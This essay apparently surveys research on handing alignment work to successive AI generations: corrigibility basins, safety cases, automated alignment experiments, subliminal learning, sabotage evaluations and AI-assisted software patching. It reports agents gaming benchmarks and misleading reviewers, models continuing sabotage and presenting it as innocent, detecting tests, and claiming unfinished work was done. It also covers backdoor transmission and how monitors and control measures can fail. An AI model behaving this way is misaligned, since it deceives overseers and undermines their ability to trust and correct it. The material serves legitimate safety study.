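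The usual picture is a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a small push but goes over the rim after a hard one. The equation has no rim, because with c at 0.5 the error moves towards 0.04 from any starting point. A real basin would presumably have one, since a badly misaligned AI would not want to repair itself. To represent that, c would have to be below 1 for small errors and above 1 for large ones. The developer would then need to know both how large its first AI's error was and how large an error had to be before it grew.

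The idea grew out of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *basin of corrigibility*. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off, and helps them do so. If it is corrigible enough, it will also help them find and fix the ways it isn't, so small faults should shrink over time. Redwood Research's essay argues that corrigibility isn't enough, because a perfectly obedient AI could still wreck a project by misjudging when a more capable model was safe to train. The AIs also need good judgement on questions where they get little or no feedback, and each generation has to improve that judgement along with its alignment.

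Greenblatt suggests that matching top human experts, both in safety research and in general judgement, is a reasonable target. Those experts disagree strongly about what to do, so this is a strange standard for a system that has to get the answer right. He guesses that it would be enough anyway, because AIs could settle many disputes with experiments and pursue several strategies in parallel. This is plausible for disputes about present models, but less so for disputes about the behaviour of much more capable ones, which may only be settled by building such a model.

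People could cover some of the early gaps. For example, if the AIs were trustworthy in everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions until a later generation could take over. Greenblatt is fairly confident that such a basin exists, but he doesn't claim to know how it works, and he thinks it may be very hard to get into. If there is no basin, people could still hand AIs other kinds of work, but they couldn't rely on a chain of AIs to keep itself aligned. They would need another plan, such as a pause of several decades while human researchers worked on alignment.

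### The deference tax

Keeping AIs in the basin takes work that doesn't make them more capable. The *deference tax* is the ratio of that work to the work of making them more capable. If a developer needs 100 units of computing power to reach a certain level of capability, and another 30 to keep AIs at that level in the basin, the tax is 30%. It would be close to zero if researchers found a method that worked at every level, and 1,000% if keeping the AIs trustworthy took ten times as much effort as making them more capable. A developer can always do less of this work by accepting more risk.

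In Redwood Research's essay, Greenblatt expects the tax to become small eventually. He thinks extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, helps safety work more than it helps capability work, and AI progress should make thinking more plentiful. Even so, the tax might add up to a substantial total along the way.

The tax ultimately uses up a project's lead time. Suppose AIs could go from the minimum level for handoff to an overwhelming level of capability in three months by improving only their own software. With the same computing power, a 100% tax would stretch this to about six months, so a rival with no tax could start three months later and arrive at the same time. The trusted AIs may not need the whole three months of lead at the start, as long as they gain time as fast as the tax uses it up. They can do this by, for example, giving other developers better alignment methods.

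Greenblatt thinks AIs that get a good start have a "pretty high" chance (">90%?") of managing the risks, given a small or moderate lead such as one month. The question mark is his, and the number is a judgement rather than a calculation. Ten independent handovers would have a 90% chance of all succeeding only if each succeeded about 99% of the time, so he must expect either few serious handovers or very reliable ones. The estimate also leaves out the chance of a bad start. If a hurried company had an even chance of a good start, and a bad one always led to failure, a 90% success rate after a good start would give it 45% overall. Greenblatt says that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that he would much rather have more time.

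### Handing off to AIs that are barely capable enough

A company that plans to hand off work to its AIs has to choose how capable they should be at that point. Greenblatt wants them only slightly more capable than the work requires, and probably no more capable than top human experts except in speed and numbers. He expects weaker AIs to be less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. They would also find it harder to seize power if the company had misjudged them, and a thief could do less with a stolen copy.

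Greenblatt mostly dismisses speed as a reason to wait for a more capable model. Even AIs at the level of human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people, while people may need several months to prepare a safe handoff. Whether the AIs then work 20 or 500 times faster matters little compared with those months. The AIs can also decide for themselves whether to build something more capable, after a much longer analysis than people would have had time for.

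Greenblatt also worries that a company may keep putting off the handoff to AIs while it continues to raise capability, and tell itself that this is the cautious choice, because handing over control sounds more frightening than training a larger model. He would welcome the delay if the company slowed its capability work in the meantime.

This advice may not work, because there may be no AIs that are only barely capable enough. Handling new questions with very little data might require learning as efficiently as the best human experts. An AI that learned that efficiently could also train on far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime, so it might quickly become superhuman in most fields. Greenblatt tentatively thinks that AIs could make up for less efficient learning with more data and their other advantages. If he is wrong, a company that waits for an AI capable of taking over the work may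 end up with one that can also overpower its developers.

Greenblatt's account of a good handoff also assumes that somebody deals with scheming separately, which Greenblatt acknowledges in the Redwood Research essay is a large part of the difficulty. The essay also sets aside poisoned training data, hijacked models and models that behave differently because they notice a test. With those problems out of the way, a developer can build tests of judgement and alignment, improve its AIs until they do well, and mostly believe the results. If scheming hasn't been ruled out, a high score could come from a trustworthy AI or a deceptive one. In practice a company would have to start improving its AIs before it knew which it had, and the improvements might not carry over to an AI that wasn't scheming. The estimate of more than 90% applies only once somebody has solved scheming, so it doesn't answer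 critics who consider scheming the central problem.

### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

A company has handed off trust when its AIs could do disastrous harm to it if they chose to. It has handed off decisions when the AIs choose what to do, either because they have formal authority or because people approve whatever they recommend. Both already happen on a small scale. A programmer who runs AI-written code without checking it for deliberate security holes has handed off trust, even if she chose every feature herself. If she also accepts the AI's choices about how to organise the program, she has handed off some decisions.

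Evidence that justifies one kind of handoff may not justify the other. A candidate for chief executive of a charity may be completely honest and willing to resign when asked, but have such different priorities that they would lead the charity in a direction its founders never intended. Similarly, an AI could obey every order and never try to seize power, yet make bad strategic decisions because it was more willing than its developers to take risks.

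The reverse mistake is to treat human decision-making as proof that people are still in control. Thousands of copies of an AI could run a company's data centres, guard its network and design the next model while a human committee approved every major step. The committee would still make the decisions, at least on paper, but the company would have handed off trust long before. Some researchers expect companies to make both mistakes, handing off trust while the AIs are still too risky and leaving decisions to humans long after people have become the slowest part of the response to outside dangers.

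Other researchers find the distinction unclear. The employees of an ordinary company could destroy it if they all acted together, but we don't usually say that its shareholders have handed off trust. It may be more useful to ask how many independent checks remain, and how many AIs would have to misbehave together to get past them. People can also lose the ability to take decision-making back from AIs. Reviewing others' solutions gives researchers little practice in producing their own, so a company that wanted to keep this ability would need some staff to do whole projects themselves, even when AIs could do them faster.

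Alignment might not be enough even if each generation successfully passes it to the next. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that people could lose control of a fully aligned system if it went far beyond what they can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They propose adjustable limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They also want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses each set capability threshold.

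### A safety case for the successor

Other industries that must prove such things use a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a chain of AIs, a safety case would set out the evidence that the step is sound at one particular handover, in a form that a sceptical reader could challenge.

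OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than an aircraft's or a nuclear plant's.

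Read as an argument, the technical guidelines would require a developer to support roughly these claims:

- Training has not rewarded bad behaviour. The evidence would include reviews of the training data and records of reward hacking.
- The successor could not have escaped during training. The developer would have to let versions of the model from the same run attack its *sandbox*, the sealed computing environment in which it trains, and every outside service it can touch.
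- Somebody would have noticed if it had tried. Live monitors should catch nearly all misaligned actions, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically. The developer would also store the AIs' activity in records that nobody can alter, so that a model couldn't cover its tracks.

The Indian Express notes that these guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, so they don't cover the moment when a successor takes over the work. OpenAI filled part of this gap two months later. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring and gives the model no live internet access, because it can't yet count on the model's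 alignment. Alignment matters more as a model gains wider access, so evidence of it matters most at a handover, when these restrictions on the successor are removed.

InfoCom reports that OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, and that it wants the test for crossing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. If this trend continues, each safety case in a chain will be harder to make than the one before, unless the trusted AIs improve monitoring faster than their successors' growing capabilities make it harder.

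Outsiders will check part of OpenAI's evidence. In November the company signed agreements with four independent assessors, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The last question affects the others, because a clean record means little if nobody could have seen an attempt. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its published reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

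He is similarly cautious about the September guidelines, which he considers far better than current practice but doubts would be enough even if OpenAI fully implemented them. They also leave out competence at alignment research, which alignment-first needs. A model could satisfy all four of Apollo's claims, with no disposition to subvert anyone, and still do that research poorly. Before putting it in charge of aligning its successor, its developers would need a further argument that it could make that successor trustworthy.

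## What experiments show about AI aligning AI

Researchers have so far tested separate parts of the process by which one AI generation would align the next. They have had AIs do alignment research, had weak models supervise stronger ones, looked for traits that pass unnoticed from one model to another, and checked whether tests would expose a badly aligned model. The AIs do best on tasks where success is easy to score, but much of the work at a real handover is not of that kind.

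### Failures that a benchmark can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents one alignment failure at a time and had them look for a training method that would reduce it. The ten failures included deception, reward hacking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). The agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and they worked on much smaller open models with at most 7 billion parameters.

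Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, chose a method, and wrote it up before it could see any result. It then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, using the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved on each:

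closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises a method for neglecting any benchmark. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 0.40, although the ordinary average would be 0.57. The program also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

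For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced bad behaviour in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through scenarios meant to provoke that behaviour. But when the agents had only one benchmark to work with, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so the result depends on people choosing a good set of benchmarks beforehand.

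For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

The comparison was unfair to the researchers, and Chen and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't improve them, while the agents learned from every attempt. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so some of it is luck. Perhaps more telling, agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea than when they chose their own. On problems like these, people may contribute more by deciding what to measure than by suggesting methods.

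The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, the agent imitated the benchmarks in its training data or tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plans. None of the flagged attempts were among the methods the researchers reported. But these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a monitor that catches clumsy cheating may do much worse against an agent that tries hard to hide it.

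Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to a real handover, in which Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to align an early version of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 (158 against 156 on an index by the research organisation Epoch AI). Anthropic had given the early version some initial alignment training but not most of its usual programme. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets, and the resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%.

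Of these experiments, this one comes closest to alignment-first in practice, but it is a small step. Sonnet 5 spent those 60 hours raising its score on the same audit that then measured its success. The audit covered only ten known failures, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. A successor might also fail in a way nobody has thought to measure, and then the agents would have no score to raise.

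### Questions without a score

Much alignment research starts with a question and no agreed measure of a good answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AIs can handle such research, although they didn't choose the questions for their relevance to alignment. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent running on Opus 4.8 then had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

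Reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their early ideas were close to the human authors' ideas. But they then tested those ideas on small datasets assembled by hand or generated artificially, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with time left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

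The agents also asked AI reviewers for feedback dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the problems that the human authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results. The research didn't improve even though the checking worked reasonably well, which is a difficulty for any plan in which AIs check one another's alignment research.

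Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures, so a poor choice of software probably doesn't explain them. They plan to test newer models, which could do better.

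Opus 4.8 powered the agents in both experiments, so the difference in results probably has more to do with the tasks. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge it. For "number-go-up" research, they only have to check whether a score improved. For normal science, they ask whether an experiment was informative and whether a hypothesis fits the data. For conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much thinking about the far future, they can judge little except the argument itself. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a number-go-up task, and Kirgis and colleagues gave theirs a task much closer to normal science. An argument that a successor will behave well in situations nobody can safely test is partly conceptual, and neither experiment covers it.

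Carlsmith would automate empirical research first because it is easier to automate than conceptual research. Large numbers of AI researchers could then test and improve the methods for checking conceptual work. That order seems sensible, but it takes time. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because testing each one took half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, and a single experiment on them could take far longer. Capability research usually gets quicker feedback, so alignment research could fall behind even as it improves.

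### Weak teachers and strong students

A trusted AI also has to supervise a successor that is better at some tasks. In 2023, Burns and colleagues proposed studying this problem with existing models by having a weak model teach a stronger one. More recently, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to a team of nine AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

Their weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The teacher labelled the examples, getting some of them wrong, and the agents looked for ways to train the student so that it would do better than its teacher. They measured progress by the performance gap recovered:

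PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the student does when it trains on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a student would be right 64.6% of the time at the researchers' PGR and 79.4% at the agents'.

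That result doesn't seem to hold generally, at least not yet. If it did, a supervisor's mistakes would hardly matter. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another of their methods failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues adapted one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect their adaptation was at fault. They also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data the agents worked with.

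The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some used changes in the score to work out hidden labels or kept whichever training run had scored best by luck. On the coding problems, they ran the programs to see which were correct instead of using the weak teacher. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers blocked some of them. Wen and colleagues therefore want people to test such methods on entirely new datasets before trusting them.

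The weak teacher's mistakes were unintentional and the strong student had no goals of its own to protect, so a high PGR (performance gap recovered) is weak evidence about whether a weak AI could supervise a strong one that was scheming.

It also isn't clear how much direction these teams need from people. Wen and colleagues' agents improved much faster when each began with a different broad line of research, because otherwise they converged on a few ideas. Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents a different human idea and saw no such benefit.

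### Traits that pass through training data

The trusted AI will probably write some of the successor's training data, and that data could pass on traits nobody intended. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data that never mentions the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a student on those numbers alone, and the student sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and one small open model.

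Later experiments used traits that matter more. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher model to count letters with 97.6% accuracy and then had it answer unrelated instructions. A student trained on these answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from about 27% to about 44%, or to about 60% when the researchers trained only certain layers of both models. A control student trained on an ordinary model's answers stayed at 26.6%. The study also found that backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger, can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

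Misalignment can also pass to a student when the training data is filtered. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) used another model to remove a misaligned teacher's bad outputs before training students on the rest. The students still became misaligned, though less often than their teachers. In another version, each student wrote its own text with the teacher's guidance. Filtering removed 15–20% of the samples in that version but made no difference to how misaligned the students became. A developer therefore can't make a possibly misaligned teacher safe to train on just by deleting the bad parts of its data.

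Giving the student a different base model from the teacher's might help. A base model is the model a developer has after the first, largest stage of training. Early experiments found no subliminal learning between models with different base models, and *Beyond Owls* reports a similar result. Its student, built on Nemotron instead of the teacher's base model, scored 9.5% at counting letters, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% with no extra training.

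*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reaches a different conclusion. It varied the models' starting weights, data, data order, size and architecture, and found that a preference could pass from teacher to student without the two needing to share any of these. Some of the disagreement may be because it used base models, while most earlier experiments used finished chat models. A new base model may still make transmission weaker or less common, but a developer shouldn't count on it to stop a serious flaw from being passed on.

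Researchers also disagree about whether the effect would occur in the full training of a successor. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. *Beyond Owls* also used LoRA, so its results don't resolve the disagreement.

In the equation for errors along a chain, each generation passes on *c* times its own error. The filtered experiments suggest that *c* is below 1 for this one route, since students were less misaligned than their teachers. But the students started out aligned, and the experiments covered only one handover. If the teacher is trustworthy, picking up its traits does no harm, so the main danger is that one undetected flaw spreads to later generations.

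Developers can also avoid much of the problem by keeping the trusted AI's writing out of the training data. Chen and colleagues barred their agents from training a model on text by the agents or by any stronger model, and 74% of the methods used the small model's own outputs instead. So an AI can improve another model's alignment without training it on examples the AI wrote, at least for failures that benchmarks measure.

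### Catching a bad successor

The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested four current Claude models in 297 scenarios where they acted as research agents inside an AI company. Some of the research would have threatened the model's own continued operation. The testers found no case in which a model began to sabotage the work of its own accord.

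If each scenario counts as one independent trial, finding no sabotage in 297 scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. At that rate, an AI workforce that completed 10,000 tasks a day would sabotage about 100 of them. The test also can't rule out sabotage in situations unlike these scenarios.

UK AISI also gave the models records of work in which an earlier agent had begun to sabotage the research, to see whether they would report it or carry on. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued from a record that contained explicit reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as more innocent than its private reasoning showed, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A company might never set up this situation deliberately, but it could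 easily arise when one model takes over another's unfinished work.

All four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when the testers asked them to, which makes their good behaviour less convincing. A model may also suspect a test without writing this down. Mythos Preview did so in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural testing, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Researchers discovered this only by examining the model's internal activity. Reading its written reasoning, which is the usual way to monitor a model, would not have revealed it.

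Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not have dangerous, coherent goals and was not deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence. It also found that the model was willing to misbehave to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases hidden what they were doing. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi accepts this view of the model but argues that a future one could pass every evaluation with fairly simple strategies if it happened to learn them unnoticed during training. As confirmation, he cites a test on a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately misalign to see whether their methods detect the problem.

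OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor, and the company cancelled the release. This shows that tests can detect at least one kind of decline between generations, and that a leading company will sometimes give up a product because of the results. The alignment-first strategy needs both to work.

Catching one badly aligned model doesn't show how many others such tests would miss. Suppose the tests catch either 95% or only 60% of badly aligned models, and both rates seem equally likely at first. Seeing one bad model caught raises the probability of the 95% rate only from 50% to 61%. To measure the rate, researchers need to know how many bad models were tested, which they can know only if they made the models bad themselves. Even then, planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that develop on their own.

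GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were also visible in its behaviour. A scheming model that recognised the tests would try not to show such faults, so catching this model is weak evidence that OpenAI would catch a schemer. It is better evidence about careless or overeager models, which may be the more common problem now.

### Sabotage or slop

AI-run alignment research could fail because a scheming AI sabotages it or because an honest AI produces slop. In early 2025, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that slop is the larger danger. He criticises work on AI control, meaning safety measures that would prevent a catastrophe even if the AIs were scheming. He thinks a catastrophe would probably come from a later, much more capable AI than the first very useful ones, whether those scheme or not. The first ones would therefore have to solve the problem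 of aligning the later one.

He imagines a company that sincerely asks its AI for a solution and gets an answer that looks right. The alignment team has little experience with superintelligence and can't test the answer by building one, so it accepts the answer. The team might ask the AI to criticise its own proposal, but arguments that satisfy these particular researchers are easier to find than a real solution. Someone might also examine the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, but its answer could still be wrong. The company then builds the successor and discovers the mistake too late, if at all.

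Wentworth thinks having more generations doesn't remove the problem, because each AI would have to get the next one to do real alignment research. He accepts 2–20% as a sensible range for the chance that early AI schemes successfully, but he thinks most of the danger is elsewhere.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of control research, replied that these are real limitations of control but don't justify giving it less than about a fifth of safety effort. He thought stopping early AIs from escaping or ruining research was robustly useful, and that sceptics should have to show that scheming isn't a problem. He also counted getting useful research out of scheming AIs as part of control. Eight months later Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but hadn't argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be unlikely or comparatively easy to fix,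 and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

Another participant in the discussion raised Leike's old worry that capability work would speed up at least as much as alignment work. Shlegeris answered that this is an objection to almost any plan without a pause. That is true, but it doesn't make the problem smaller, and it would be a reason to want a pause.

So far, observations of real models mostly support Wentworth. UK AISI found no spontaneous sabotage, but slop is easy to find. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt describes AIs that claim to have finished when they haven't, play down problems and sometimes cheat on very hard tasks without making that clear. A second AI that reviews the work often accepts the first one's account. Runs in which the AI cheats can look better to a reviewer than runs that achieve more. Greenblatt doesn't think the AIs are deliberately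 sabotaging anything. He mainly blames training that rewarded work for looking good to a grader.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* draws mostly on its author's own use of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on unusually hard, long tasks, so typical users will see less of the behavior it describes. Still, an AI company employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" made some criticisms in the comments but did not dispute the post's particular claims.

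One reason to worry less about slop is that it may just reflect a lack of ability. A participant in the discussion of *Anti-slop interventions* suggested that more powerful AI, if aligned, would help people make fewer mistakes. But Greenblatt thinks AIs are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it, especially where the work is hard to check. In April 2026 he gave about a 70% chance that the specific faults he described would be greatly reduced within a year, but he thought similar faults would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. Much of the research needed for a handover involves such tasks.

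Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain how an alignment programme could mislead its developers even if no AI is scheming. They share the critics' worry that training AIs on human approval passes on the judges' blind spots. AIs may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an AI might give a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Later experiments usually expose such errors in physics, but alignment developers might discover them only after releasing a dangerous model.

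Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how developers combine individually sound pieces of evidence. Suppose four studies suggest that a successor is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all four mislead is 0.16%. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%. Copies of one model are likely to share assumptions and could produce hundreds of such studies, so a developer might mistake many studies for strong evidence.

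Carlsmith is more hopeful that people can learn to judge the AIs' work. They can evaluate the output by reading it with other AIs' help in finding flaws, and the process that produced it by studying whether an AI that does good work on tasks people can check also does good work on tasks they can't. He doubts that AI help would let ordinary crowd workers judge new research in string theory. But he thinks careful study of an AI's behaviour could be very powerful, provided the AI isn't scheming. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve the problem, because they want AIs to do other hard-to-check work, but their solutions might come too late or not carry over to alignment.

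Scheming weakens much of this. A schemer could do excellent work only when people could check it, or hold back research it could do. Developers would then have to prevent scheming, detect it, or get good research out of schemers anyway. Carlsmith finds the last option "quite scary". It would depend mainly on people's ability to judge the output directly, which they also need to catch slop.

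## How AI labour becomes working defences

Hardening work takes four steps to provide lasting protection. Someone has to find a weakness, devise a remedy, install it wherever the weakness exists, and maintain it. For a software flaw, this means finding the faulty code, writing a correction (a *patch*), installing it on every affected machine, and checking that later changes don't reintroduce the flaw. For a new virus, it means detecting the virus, designing a vaccine or finding a mask that stops it, supplying billions of people, and replacing stocks before they expire.

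AI speeds up the first two steps most, because they are largely reading, reasoning and testing on a computer. Installation and maintenance depend more on factories, regulators and the staff who look after particular machines. Suppose, realistically, that people take two weeks to write a patch and organisations take another 87 days to install it. If an AI writes the patch in 45 minutes, which is hundreds of times faster, the machines are protected after 87 days instead of 101, only 14% sooner.

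### Finding and repairing software flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the US military's research agency DARPA, tested whether AI could do the first two steps without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code based on real software, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% found and 25% patched in the semifinal a year earlier. Teams submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes, and each task cost about $152.

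Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but the systems also found 18 natural flaws and produced 11 patches for such flaws. DARPA then paid the finalists to try their systems on important open-source software. They had found 83 flaws by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview before any public release. Anthropic (2026) said AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Within about a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier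 version with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May the model had found 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. People had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real, though not all were serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

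Anthropic expected many more patches to arrive soon, because maintainers conventionally have 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, but few had arrived by November. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records, with only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added 11,813 findings since early September, but only 15 fixes.

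These numbers make the maintainers look slower than they are, since nobody had told them about most of the findings. Anthropic's records are probably incomplete too, because Garrity traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to the company's work. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) provides counts for a fairer comparison. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, maintainers had fixed 217 of the findings they received and had yet to fix 4,866, so even by this measure they had fixed only about 4%.

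Checking the findings is slow as well. In October Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand. It now offers a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves, but this adds work for people who already have too much. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could count, the project had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. About one in four assessed reports therefore described a real flaw. One project may not be typical, but bad reports are especially harmful here because they take time from the people who write and approve the patches.

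Companies can act faster on their own code because they don't have to wait for volunteers. Anthropic's customers used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. *Daybreak* (2026), OpenAI's description of its programme for defenders, reports that people had marked more than 70,000 findings from the company's scanning tool as fixed, and that software had classed over 500,000 as fixed. These are OpenAI's own counts, and they don't show how many of the flaws were dangerous.

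Even large organisations seem to have a backlog of unpatched flaws. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports a total of over 135,000, including Anthropic's own findings, and just over 9,300 patches. If each patch fixed one flaw, about 7% of the flaws would be fixed, but one patch can fix several. The partners' figures also come from only 33 organisations.

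More AI labour could help if developers used it to check and repair code rather than to find more flaws. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits pay experts to check flaws and patches before maintainers see them. Their first five-day effort produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of accepted patches. But experts are also scarce, and many projects have very few people who can approve a change. A study by the Linux Foundation and Harvard found that in 94% of the widely used projects it examined, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year.

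### From a patch to a protected machine

Organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to have used, according to a Moody's report covered in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). The delay depends heavily on the type of machine. Cybernews' *Exploited vulnerabilities reveal hackers' push for control* cites Microsoft's figures of about two weeks for Windows workstations and more than a month for Windows servers. Linux servers can take over ten weeks, and the appliances that direct network traffic can go unpatched for more than a year. A hospital or power company may have to test a patch and schedule a shutdown before installing it.

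Attackers can be much quicker. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 followed 43 serious, newly exploited flaws and found an average of three days between disclosure and attack. Cybernews also reports figures from VulnCheck that put the median at 80 days, but attackers exploited 23.4% of flaws within 24 hours.

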